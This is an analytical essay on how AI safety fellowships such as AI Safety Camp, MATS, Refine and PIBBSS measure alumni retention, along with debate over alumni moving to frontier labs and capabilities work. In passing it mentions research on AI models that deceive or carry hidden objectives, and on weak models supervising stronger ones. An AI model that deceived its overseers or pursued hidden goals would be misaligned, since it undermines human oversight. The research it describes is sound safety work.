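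Holton compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals. The fund paid an average of $53,000 for a year of training in AI safety and roughly $80,000 for a year of research. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to comparing the cost of creating a researcher with the cost of employing one, because the second depends on the first. He thought the field lacked mentors more than money.

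The value of a new researcher also depends on how long the person stays, which Holton and Yagudin did not measure. In the comments, Holton tried assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would work for ten years, which gives 333 years of research per million dollars. A reader replied that this was far too optimistic compared with a model from the Center for AI Safety, which discounts each later year by 20% and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton cut his estimate to about 75 years per million dollars, or about $13,000 per year of research. He added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the 75 years.

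### Few papers, and a cluster of alumni at Apollo

A day after the assessment came out, the organisers, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), quoted its figure of $12,000 to $30,000 in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for money to keep the program going. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, suspected that funders had good reasons for refusing.

One of Kwa's complaints was that the camp produced few papers. Only two of those on its fundraising page dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference, although the latest camp alone had 52 participants. Linsefors replied that most of the value lies in what people learn, and that the list leaves out everything alumni publish afterwards. Another former participant, who posts as Laplace, pointed out that the page listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped.

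Kwa's second and more serious complaint was about how to measure the camp's value. He argued that a few researchers produce most of the value, so the total value of alumni's research matters more than how many alumni become researchers. Linsefors agreed that this was important, and thought the camp had some very successful alumni but was less sure whether they had needed the camp.

The best evidence on that point comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. AI Safety Camp counts two founders and four employees of Apollo among its alumni. Laplace, who worked at Apollo, estimated in January 2024 that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp. Laplace was still working on a project that had begun at the 2022 camp, and thought there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without the camp. Laplace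 was well placed to judge this, but had also just given the camp €5,000.

Kwa also objected that the camp had commissioned its own evaluation. Laplace agreed that an independent one would be better evidence but wondered who would have paid for it. Arb had reasons to be kind to the camp, but Holton led with 7.9% when he or she could have led with the 17% from the survey or the 21% from the publication search.

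A funder's doubts may matter more, because they concern whether the estimate still applies. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the 2023 camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought well of the earlier camps, but he found the people leading the new projects much weaker and recommended against a grant. By then the camp let little-known researchers propose and lead projects, and Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan and a coherent account of how it might reduce risk. She argued that this lets the camp reach people more selective programs overlook. Laplace thought the newer projects looked no worse than the earlier ones. Arb's estimate of 5 to 10% comes entirely from camps before this change, and enough time has now passed to repeat the search on the 2023 and 2024 participants.

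### The camp's own totals

In its 2025 appeal, AI Safety Camp reported that alumni had founded ten organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety, and that camp projects had gone on to receive $1.4 million in grants. The appeal also lists the positions by employer. By type, they come to:

- 29 jobs
- at least 16 founders
- 7 internships
- 4 scholarships
- 1 contract

The 43 must therefore include some positions that were not ordinary jobs. The 45 known jobs and founders represent at most 12% of the roughly 380 people who took part in the first nine camps, since one person may have held two of the posts. The organisers list only the positions they know about and believe many more alumni are working in the field as doctoral students or independent researchers.

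The list is also cumulative, so it still includes seven positions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. It includes a job at OpenAI too, although the organisers consider working there harmful on balance.

### Why 5 to 10% can't be compared with 80%

Selective full-time programs report that near 80% of their alumni work in the field. It would be easy to conclude that they do ten times as well as AI Safety Camp, but most of the gap comes from what each side counts. The camp's own participants produce very different figures under different definitions:

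| What counts | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety, or has a side project in it | 17 of 24 who replied | 71% |
| Has written anything on AI or AI safety, blog posts included | 67 of 101 looked up | 66% |
| Has a publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% |
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| The same, with no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 8% |

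The 71% is the closest of these to the figures that fellowships advertise, because it comes from alumni who answered a survey and includes people who were committed before they arrived. It is looser in one way, because it also counts people who have only a side project. Arb's 8% leaves out nearly everyone who might have become a researcher anyway. An ordinary retention figure would count a machine learning researcher who already planned to work on alignment as a success if she stayed, but Holton would have excluded her.

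In his comment on the assessment, Kidd said that MATS mostly speeds up people who might enter AI safety anyway, and that it strongly recommends taking an introductory course before applying. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, likewise looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. Such programs reach people after the least interested have dropped out, while AI Safety Camp reaches many who have not yet decided whether to enter the field.

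MATS is also more selective. Kidd put its acceptance rate at about 15%, whereas one former participant recalled that the camp accepted around 80% of applicants in 2018. The camp has since become harder to enter. Its tenth edition received 405 applications for 32 projects, so it would have accepted about 40% if each project had five people, as in 2024.

Some people also pass through both kinds of program. One reader of the assessment had left a job, spent four months on a camp project, done two rounds of MATS and then done independent research for about a year. MATS can count that person as retained, and the camp can count them as converted. Kidd suggested judging each program by how well it moves people from one stage to the next. One of the camp's organisers rejected the idea of stages because some people attend the camp more than once, and one of the previous year's project leaders had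 returned as a participant in someone else's project.

A fairer comparison would apply Holton's test to MATS fellows, removing those with earlier research experience and counting how many of the rest began publishing on AI safety. MATS might still have the higher rate, but it would probably be far below 80%.

### Refine: zero out of five

Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran Refine in 2022 for people with unusual ways of thinking about alignment. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, had attended AI Safety Camp. He wanted participants to develop their own radically different research agendas rather than join an established one under a mentor.

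There were five participants. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November 2022, a few weeks after the program ended, Shimi reported what they were doing next:

- Two were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones.
- One was still working out an idea.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
- One wanted more training before working directly on alignment.

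Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5. Counting any work on AI safety would have given 4 out of 5 for the same people, and counting only research would have given 3. Some participants had already worked in alignment before Refine. Linda Linsefors, for instance, had a doctorate in physics and had started AI Safety Camp years earlier.

Shimi concluded that Refine had missed its target, and he blamed his own choices for that. He still thought the program had some value. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most of them to contribute something to the field.

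Recruitment was the first of these. Shimi had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups where people already discussed AI risk, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought PIBBSS had done better, though it too had struggled to attract social scientists. If he had run the programme again, he would have approached people in such fields directly.

He would also have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start on alignment immediately, could cope with working alone, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Each of the five participants fell short on at least one of these. He would have begun with exercises, such as finding flaws in existing accounts of the alignment problem, and a brief overview of current research. Instead, he had spent much of the time discussing his own concepts and commenting on participants' ideas, which took longer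 because they did not yet understand the problem well.

Refine did not have a second round. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was growing fast, and Shimi thought his research at Conjecture on how to approach alignment was more neglected than training newcomers. He had also come to doubt the goal, arguing that training other people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done, to the next generation. In the comments, he said the only part of Refine he did not expect MATS to replace was reaching people with very different backgrounds, which PIBBSS might do.

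Zero out of five is weak evidence of failure. Even if each participant had a one-in-ten chance of producing a truly new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time.

Shimi also gave his verdict too early to include what may be Refine's most important result. LessWrong's *Refine* shows that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was writing posts for the program in September 2022. He later persuaded Paul Riechers that Riechers's physics mattered for alignment, and helped to found Timaeus. He may be the participant who Shimi said had found a neglected way to help the field grow, though Shimi gave no names. Simplex and Timaeus both follow the kind of unusual agenda that Refine was meant to produce, but their agendas came from established academics whom Gietelink Oldenziel had sought out. Whether Refine had anything to do with his search is unknown.

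## Two larger records: the MATS alumni survey and a dataset of 647 fellows

The claim that about 80% of fellows stay in the field rests mainly on the surveys and totals that MATS has published about its own alumni and on Christopher Clay's set of 647 LinkedIn profiles.

Both records include people who did not come from other disciplines, and neither reports results by home field. They matter because they are the largest available, and because MATS admits trained researchers as well as students. Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, counted 12 people with finished doctorates among the 90 in MATS's summer 2024 cohort. PIBBSS had 12 fellows in total that summer.

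### 72 answers from about 157 alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two people, or 46%, answered, which implies a total of about 157 alumni. Of those who answered, 35 (49%) had a job or internship in alignment or in control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is not aligned. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. Together, these two groups were 56 people, or 78% of respondents, and MATS put that percentage at the top of its report.

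The other 85 alumni did not answer. With N = 157, n = 72 and s = 56, the formula for missing answers gives

56/157 = 36% ≤ true retention ≤ (56 + 157 − 72)/157 = 90%

If people who did not answer were no more likely to have stayed than those who answered, the top of the range falls to 78%. For jobs and internships alone, the same assumption narrows the range from 22%–76% to 22%–49%.

These figures also combine people who finished the program at different times. Members of the first cohort had been out for about two years, and those from summer 2023 for less than one. MATS did not publish separate rates for the four cohorts, so the figures can't show whether people leave the field over time.

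Respondents chose their own category, which would have been hard for some. One was back at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project, and might well become a bridge. Another had returned to ordinary academic work, with a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment, but still thought about alignment in their spare time. A third was certainly still active in the field, but had gone from MATS to two more programs, an introductory fellowship they had just finished and an AI Safety Camp project they were still working on.

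### Is a six-month grant a job?

Of the 56 people MATS counted as retained, 21 were working independently. That category could include both a researcher with a year's funding and one living on savings between applications.

Many independent researchers depend on short grants. One respondent, who had applied for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". When a critic raised this complaint, Kidd accepted part of it. He wanted some MATS scholars to have one or two years to explore research directions "without 6-month grant timelines looming over them".

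A smaller follow-up shows what can happen next. After the main program, some MATS scholars go on to an extension, in which they continue their research with less supervision. In spring 2024, 36 people did so for four months, mostly with grants they had to win themselves. MATS reached 18 of them about five months after the extension ended:

- 11 were working full time on AI safety, and four more were doing some work related to it.
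- Six were independent researchers.
- Four were pursuing doctorates.
- Three had no paid position of any kind.

The categories overlap, since an independent researcher can also work full time on AI safety. Half of the group did not answer, so the share working full time on AI safety could be from 31% to 81%. MATS had also already selected these people twice, based on their mentors' endorsements and their research plans.

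Few of them had planned to work independently. Nearly all of the 16 people who answered a survey at the end of the extension named an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS later found that few had ended up where they had planned, and that several were continuing independently while they looked for a permanent post. Most of those who had considered independent research had worried about its stability.

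So for many people independent research seems to be a way of waiting for a job, though it can still end well. Marius Hobbhahn did independent alignment research before he came to run Apollo Research, and a survey taken during that time would have placed him in the less secure group.

A rough calculation shows how much the waiting could matter. Suppose a researcher has a 70% chance of winning each new six-month grant. Two years of work takes four grants, so someone who already holds the first has a 34% chance of winning the other three. At that rate, about seven of the 21 independents in the 2024 survey would still be living on grants two years later. Some of the other 14 would have found alignment jobs, and the rest would have left the field. Nobody has published the real renewal rate or estimated how many of the 14 would be in each group.

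It would therefore be misleading to call the 78% stable retention. The 49% in jobs and internships is closer, though internships end too.

### MATS's later totals

In January 2026 Ryan Kidd of MATS said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that 80% of 446 past fellows had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety", and added that some of them were independent researchers with grants. In its call for the summer 2026 program, MATS described the same 80% as working "directly in AI safety/security". By September 2026 the number of participants had risen to 631 and the share had fallen to 75%, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

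| Date | People covered | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% | A job or internship in alignment or control, or independent alignment research |
| December 2024 | 18 of 36 extension scholars | 61% | Full-time work on AI safety |
| January 2026 | 446 past fellows | 80% | Work in AI safety, including independent research on grants |
| September 2026 | Alumni, from 631 participants | 75% | Work in AI alignment, transparency and security |

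The three larger figures use three different definitions, so they are a less consistent record than they appear. The last two are also hard to check because MATS does not report alongside them how many alumni it traced, and this omission matters more than the five-point drop.

Kidd wrote after the 2024 survey that MATS was looking up every alumnus separately, since the survey was incomplete and most people's jobs were public. The newer totals could be much more reliable than the 78% if they come from that search, but less reliable if they come from another survey. MATS ran a survey in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered, about 28% of the 446 alumni. If the share among those respondents were 80%, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 94%.

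That survey is a poor source in other ways. In its table of outcomes, MATS puts 94% of the 18 respondents from one group at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same group at frontier labs, so the two columns can't both show where people mainly work. The written summary also gives a lower range for safety organisations than the table. Almost a third of the 106 people in the table came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had only just finished or were still at MATS.

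The extension also makes the newer totals harder to interpret. Kidd said that about 75% of fellows continue into it, now usually for six months and sometimes for twelve. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026. If 75% of 120 fellows stayed on, they would number 90, or 14% of everyone who has ever taken part. Fellows in the extension are doing alignment research, but in a program that MATS runs for a fixed period. It is unclear whether MATS counts them in its 75% total. A figure that excluded everyone still in the extension, and everyone who had finished it within the past year, would better measure who stays.

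Kidd's employment figure also needs a definition of "employed". He thought about 98% of past fellows were employed in some capacity, which would leave about nine out of 446 without work. The late 2024 follow-up had found three out of 18 without work. Job prospects may have improved substantially in a year, or Kidd may have used a broader definition of employment.

### What MATS knows about home fields

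MATS does not say how many of its physicists, biologists or lawyers stayed. Its 2024 report gives respondents' highest degrees (40% bachelor's, 40% master's, 20% doctorate) but not their subjects. MATS broke down the 2025 survey by cohort.

Some people from other fields have done well. Joseph Bloom, who has degrees in computational biology and statistics, took part in MATS and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. MATS features both alumni to attract applicants, so their careers aren't evidence of how people from other fields usually fare.

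MATS has better information than it publishes. It now scores applicants to its empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models, using a formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding the scores together, MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the projects they chose, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. If an interpretability researcher and an ecologist both score 8 out of 10 on everything, the interpretability researcher's total stays at 8 while the ecologist's falls to 6.4. In practice the ecologist's total would probably be even lower, because half of the technical score depends on machine learning engineering.

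This is reasonable for a program that wants people who can start experiments at once. But it means that anyone who gets into this track from a distant field has overcome a disadvantage, although MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they reason well and show promise. Even if those people stayed as often as everyone else, PIBBSS could not assume that its own fellows would too.

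MATS could still use the labels to report in 2028 how many of its "direct", "adjacent" and "distant" fellows from summer 2026 were working on alignment. The labels are not quite the same as home fields, because they depend on the projects a person applied for. But the figures would come closer to measuring what happens to outsiders than anything a large program has published so far.

### Clay's 647 profiles

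Clay covered more programs and did not have to wait for anyone to reply. In the summer of 2025 he searched by hand for people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. He found 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, but only 31 from PIBBSS. Some were still in their fellowships. (The numbers for the nine programs add up to 665, presumably because some people appear under more than one.)

Clay's preliminary count found that about 80% of fellowship alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged whether each person's work qualified. When a reader asked how he had defined "working in AI safety", he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He called the figure directional, and it should be treated only as a rough indication.

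The lack of a definition matters a lot because the group is so mixed. The nine programs include Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI, and Talos, which places people in European policy. Depending on how strict the reader is, a reporter and a civil servant with a broad technology brief might both count or both be left out. If Clay also included people who were still in a fellowship, they would all have counted as "working in AI safety" by default.

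The alumni Clay did not find are an equally serious problem. If he found half of all alumni, the top of his estimate, and 80% of those had stayed, true retention could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If he found only a third, it could be anywhere from 27% to 93%.

The true figure is probably below 80%, because people who leave the field, for example to return to banking, have little reason to keep a three-month AI safety fellowship on their LinkedIn profiles. One reader noticed that Clay had found only 218 of the 446 fellows MATS claimed, and suspected that many of the rest had left the field and no longer mentioned the program. The reader added that some senior safety researchers may have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. That would make the 80% figure too low, but it seems likely to affect fewer people.

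Clay was reassured that MATS had reported nearly the same share. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because about a third of his profiles were MATS fellows and the two records partly describe the same people. Both also miss alumni who have lost touch with the field, the survey because they ignore it and the dataset because they edit their profiles, so both shares could be too high.

### Fellows who take another fellowship

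Clay counted repeat fellowships more carefully, reading them directly from the profiles. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he was studying, 72 (11.1% of the 647) had done one after, and some had done both.

| Program | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
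| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

ERA looks like a first step for many people, while MATS looks more like a later one. The true numbers are probably higher, because Clay expected people to leave less prestigious programs off their profiles. MATS's low figure may also be partly due to its extension. Fellows who can stay for another six months have less need to apply elsewhere, and the extension does not look like a second fellowship on their profiles.

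Clay thought it inefficient that so many people did another fellowship at the same level. Readers were less worried, with one comparing it to a student doing several internships and another pointing out that changing careers might take one person three months and another six. The second argument seems especially right for people from other disciplines, since a philosopher, for example, may need one fellowship to find out what the problems are and another to learn to run experiments.

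A second fellowship can be the start of a long stay in the field, as it was for Thomas Larsen. He took part in MATS in summer 2022 and again the next winter, then worked at MIRI, founded an advocacy organisation and became a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Others may repeat a fellowship because nobody has offered them a job. At the end of the 2024 extension, some scholars wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option.

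A retention figure doesn't distinguish these cases unless it counts fellowships separately. If all 72 people were in their later fellowship when Clay looked, and he counted all of them as working in AI safety, removing them from that count would lower his 80% to 69%. The real effect must be smaller, because many had finished that fellowship long before he looked.

### Three people from PIBBSS

Only one program in Clay's data, PIBBSS, was built for people from other fields. Of the 31 PIBBSS fellows he found, three (9.7%) had gone on to another fellowship. That is close to the average, but it may not mean that people from distant disciplines repeat fellowships about as often as everyone else.

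Three people are too few to support that conclusion. With one fewer, the rate would have been 6.5%, slightly below that of MATS, and with one more, it would have been 12.9%, above that of GovAI. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, a range that includes the rate for every program in the table.

They were not a random sample, either. PIBBSS had about 70 fellows by the end of 2025 if that year's cohort was the usual size, so Clay found fewer than half. In principle, anywhere from three to 42 of the 70 could have had a later fellowship. Eleni Angelou's move to GovAI is one known case. Kidd adds that several PIBBSS fellows and affiliates have done MATS, including Magdalena Wache from the 2024 PIBBSS cohort. He does not say which program each did first.

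The row also doesn't show how many stayed in the field. The 28 people without a later fellowship might include some who work at Anthropic, some who teach philosophy and some who have left AI entirely. The row shows only that at least three PIBBSS alumni went on to another fellowship and at least five had already done one before PIBBSS. The second number is relevant to how much credit PIBBSS can claim for bringing its fellows into the field.

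Someone could use Clay's data to answer the larger question. LinkedIn profiles usually list degrees, so they could sort the 647 people by home field and compare what share of the biologists and of the computer scientists were still in AI safety. Clay suggested a project much like this, on how academic background relates to the path people take, and offered to share the data with anyone who had a good use for it. The project would need a written definition of AI safety work and a second person to check the judgements. Each of the more common fields would have perhaps a few dozen people, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

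### What a comparison group would add

Neither record shows what the fellowships changed. MATS asked about this in its 2024 survey, and 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. (The retention figure is also 78%, by coincidence.) The survey answer is hard to use because it includes "possibly," which almost anyone could agree to. One respondent thought they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was not sure this was a good thing.

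People are poor judges of what they would have done in different circumstances. MATS is in an unusually good position to make the comparison Thomas-Walters proposed, between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied, some 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked the applicants in the last stage, and MATS waitlisted some of those who narrowly missed an offer.

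Suppose MATS followed 120 fellows and 120 applicants who narrowly missed selection, and found 18 months later that 75% of the fellows and 60% of the other applicants worked on AI safety. The 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it would probably not be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the size of a PIBBSS summer cohort, the margin would be about 29 points.

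The comparison would be flawed because some people who narrowly miss MATS join other fellowships, and others reapply to MATS and get in. If many do, the gap between the two groups would show how much MATS adds over the next best program, but little about what fellowships as a whole achieve. MATS would have to record what the people who narrowly missed did in the meantime.

Researchers in other sciences have done this kind of follow-up for years. Carney and Neishi (2010), in *Bridging Disciplinary Divides*, studied graduates of IGERT, a US National Science Foundation program that trained doctoral students across disciplines. They surveyed 869 IGERT graduates and 827 people with doctorates from similar departments that had no such program, with response rates of 74% and 52%, respectively. Of the IGERT graduates, 84% worked on projects that combined two or more disciplines, compared with 73%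 of the others. Some of that 11-point difference may come from who applied, since 85% of the IGERT graduates had been keen on interdisciplinary study before they started, against 75% of the comparison group. A later study of the foundation's graduate fellowships, NORC (2015), came closer to what Thomas-Walters has in mind because it compared the fellows with applicants who had received only an honourable mention.

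The gap between fellows and near misses could be larger for people from distant fields than for others. A computer scientist whom MATS turns down can apply to several similar programs and read the same papers in the meantime, whereas a neuroscientist may go back to the laboratory. MATS could check this by comparing the gap for applicants it labelled "distant" with the gap for those it labelled "direct".

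## Moves to frontier labs and into capabilities work

Before his PIBBSS fellowship, Jan Kirchner was a doctoral student in Frankfurt, where he studied how connections and activity patterns form in the young visual cortex. He now works on alignment at Anthropic. PIBBSS presents his career as a success, but some people in the field think sending talented scientists to frontier labs like Anthropic does more harm than good.

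### From the visual cortex to Anthropic

Kirchner was most likely a fellow in 2022, PIBBSS's first summer, because he was at OpenAI by 2023. In November 2022, he and Samuel Nellessen published an essay on his blog, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, about using ideas from neuroscience to translate concepts between a human's picture of the world and a machine's. The blog had no new posts after January 2023. In *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*, an Offspring Magazine podcast, he described how he applied to OpenAI and what he did on its alignment team. He later moved to Anthropic, and Principles of Intelligence listed him as a researcher there in February 2026.

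He has worked mainly on supervising and checking AI models. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* mentions his part in research on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a smaller model supervises a more capable one. The smaller model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems that outperform them. He has also worked on ways to detect whether a model has a hidden objective. The profile also credits him with helping to write the technical report on GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, so his time there was not entirely separate from the company's main product.

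Kirchner seems to have left neuroscience. When he resumed the blog in June 2025, he wrote first about AI, and his posts in the spring of 2026 included some on pricing and estimation. He thus switched fields to alignment, unlike Daniel Herrmann, who connects alignment with philosophy while working in a philosophy department.

Trenton Bricken also came to Anthropic, from biology. According to The Transmitter's profile *Trenton Bricken*, he has a doctorate in systems biology from Harvard and works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is enabling the company's model Claude to detect misalignment automatically. He had been interested in AI for years, having designed his own undergraduate degree around biological and artificial intelligence. The profile mentions no fellowship, which suggests that some scientists would reach a lab's safety team without a program like PIBBSS.

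### How many do capabilities work

The published figures on capabilities work and lab employment cover very different groups of people.

| Figure | People behind it | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, since withdrawn | 5 MATS alumni | Chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" in a survey | 2024 |
| 1.4% | 1 of 72 MATS respondents | The same answer, after corrections | Early to mid 2024 |
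| 4.1% | 3 of 74 MATS respondents | The same answer, with two late replies added | September 2024 |
| About 4.5% | About 30 of Clay's 647 fellows | At a frontier lab, but not explicitly on a safety team | Summer 2025 |
| 8 to 1 | MATS alumni, number not given | People in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role | March 2026 |

The first three figures come from one survey. MATS originally reported 7%, based on five people. Two of them had not finished the program early enough to be included in the survey, and two others had answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. That left one person out of 72. Kidd explained that adding the two late replies would give 4.1%, but he thought this misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. He was right that adding only the people who chose capabilities would inflate the figure, but adding all the late replies would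 have been better than adding only those two or none.

MATS also published the three alumni's descriptions of their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which does not sound like capabilities work.

Missing answers could change the estimate more than any of these corrections. Of about 157 alumni, 85 did not respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 55%. The high end is very unlikely, but 1.4% is probably too low because people who leave the field are less likely to respond.

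Clay's 4.5% is not the share of fellows doing capabilities work. Some of the 30 fellows it counts may work on security, policy or recruitment at a frontier lab, and it leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. Job titles don't always show which team a person is on. Kirchner at OpenAI and Bricken at Anthropic, for example, have both held the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't specify a team.

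The ratio of 8 to 1 appeared in a comment on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The commenter is almost certainly Kidd, since he writes of "our alumni" and revises an estimate that Kidd published in 2023. In its publicity for summer 2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, so the January figure of 80% may never have covered all 446 past fellows. If the ratio describes these pre-2025 graduates, about 10% of them were in capabilities roles.

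That is seven times the survey figure, and chance alone doesn't explain the gap. Even if the 72 respondents had been a random sample, finding one person in a capabilities role among them would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7.5%, but not 10%. The later figure draws on what Kidd calls longitudinal career data, which may include people who didn't answer the survey. It also includes later cohorts, and alumni of the earlier ones had two more years to change jobs. MATS may also have defined capabilities roles differently. The 8 to 1 ratio is probably the better guide to where MATS alumni work now, but confirming that would require MATS to publish the counts behind it.

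None of these figures covers only people from other disciplines. PIBBSS reported in an appeal for its affiliate program that alumni had found safety positions at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it did not say how many, or whether others had taken capabilities jobs. Clay found 31 PIBBSS fellows. At his overall rate, one or two of them would be at a frontier lab outside its safety teams, which is too few to show whether scientists from distant fields are more or less likely to end up there.

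### The argument from a smaller field

The main reason not to worry much about these moves is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. Another commenter on Bergal's post illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a program sends 500 more into each, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The program would have improved the balance even though half its alumni went into capabilities.

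In general, if C people work on capabilities and S on safety, a program that sends c into the first and s into the second improves the balance whenever

c/s < C/S

With the invented numbers, a program would make the balance worse only if it sent more than ten people into capabilities work for each one it sent into safety. If MATS sends eight into safety for each one into capabilities, it is far from that ratio.

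The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is the right thing to measure if the two groups are racing to finish fixed amounts of work. Suppose C capabilities researchers need W person-years to build a dangerous system, and S safety researchers need V person-years to learn how to control it. The safety researchers finish first if V/S < W/C, or equivalently C/S < W/V, so only the ratio of the two groups matters for a given W and V.

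But some preparations, such as passing laws, take a certain amount of time however many people work on them. In a reply to Kidd, Garrett Baker pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers speeds it up only so far. In the example, 500 more capabilities researchers would make that field 5% larger. If progress sped up by as much, a dangerous system that had been five years away would arrive about three months sooner, and people drafting laws would have three months less. The real loss would probably be smaller, because progress also depends on companies' supply of chips and electricity.

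In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), MATS estimated that one additional safety researcher was worth 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy discoveries left and most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". The 2026 comment put the ratio at about 100, but accepted 10 as a reasonable estimate. Neither gave a calculation for these numbers.

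Even the lowest estimate, that one safety researcher offsets five median capabilities researchers, strongly favours MATS. At that rate, eight safety researchers offset 40, so the one person who goes into capabilities would have to speed up AI as much as 40 median researchers before the program did net harm.

The weak point is the word "median", because the two alumni known to work on pretraining at Anthropic are helping to build leading models, which is among the most consequential capabilities work. It would still be unusual for one person to count for as much as 40. But Thomas Kwa's objection to head counts at AI Safety Camp applies here too. If a few alumni produce most of a program's benefits, a few could also do most of its harm.

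Limiting the growth of safety organisations also has drawbacks. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd recalls an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement around AI safety, because rapid growth would dilute the quality of the field. Frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, a rate that makes a company 8 to 27 times as large in three years. If safety organisations grow more slowly because they worry about helping capabilities, they fall further behind these companies anyway.

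### When safety research makes AI more useful

All of these calculations assume that safety work and capabilities work are separate. Kidd himself doubts this, and said on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that "all safety work is capabilities work".

Kidd's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF as a way to steer models. It also made models much better at following instructions, which helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success drew far more money into building stronger models. Kidd was evenly split on whether RLHF had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought somebody else would soon have invented it.

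He also doubted that the field would have gained much if ChatGPT had come out a year or two later, since so few people worked on safety at the time. Stronger models had also made new research possible, such as experiments on whether AI systems can expose each other's mistakes in a debate. This is a reasonable answer about research, but a delay would also have given governments more time, though they might not have used it, since most paid little attention to AI risk before ChatGPT.

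A critic commenting on Bergal's post went further, arguing that some alignment work makes the next model behave well enough to sell but would fail on a system far more capable than people. If such work never leads to methods that work on stronger systems, its main effect may be to let companies move faster, and the people doing it should be counted as working on capabilities. The critic no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument.

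The argument from a smaller field would reverse only if a large share of the alumni counted as safety researchers were really helping capabilities. Suppose a program has 90 alumni, 80 working on safety and 10 on capabilities, and the background ratio is still the invented one of 10 capabilities researchers to 1 safety researcher. If half of the 80 are really helping capabilities, the program has added 50 people to capabilities and 40 to safety, which still improves the balance. The balance gets worse only if at least 72 of the 80 are helping capabilities. Someone who thinks nearly all current alignment research helps capabilities should therefore oppose these programs, but thinking that half of it does is not reason enough, at least if researchers on each side count equally.

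Kirchner's research shows how hard it would be to separate safety work from capabilities work. If a weak supervisor can reliably get good behaviour from a much stronger model, people have a better chance of controlling systems whose work they can't check. But a company could also use the same method to train a stronger product.

### Should safety researchers work at the labs?

Some critics care more about where alumni work than what they research. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to draw people into work on existential risk. The commenter added that if those efforts are held responsible for the three companies, they have probably done more harm than good so far.

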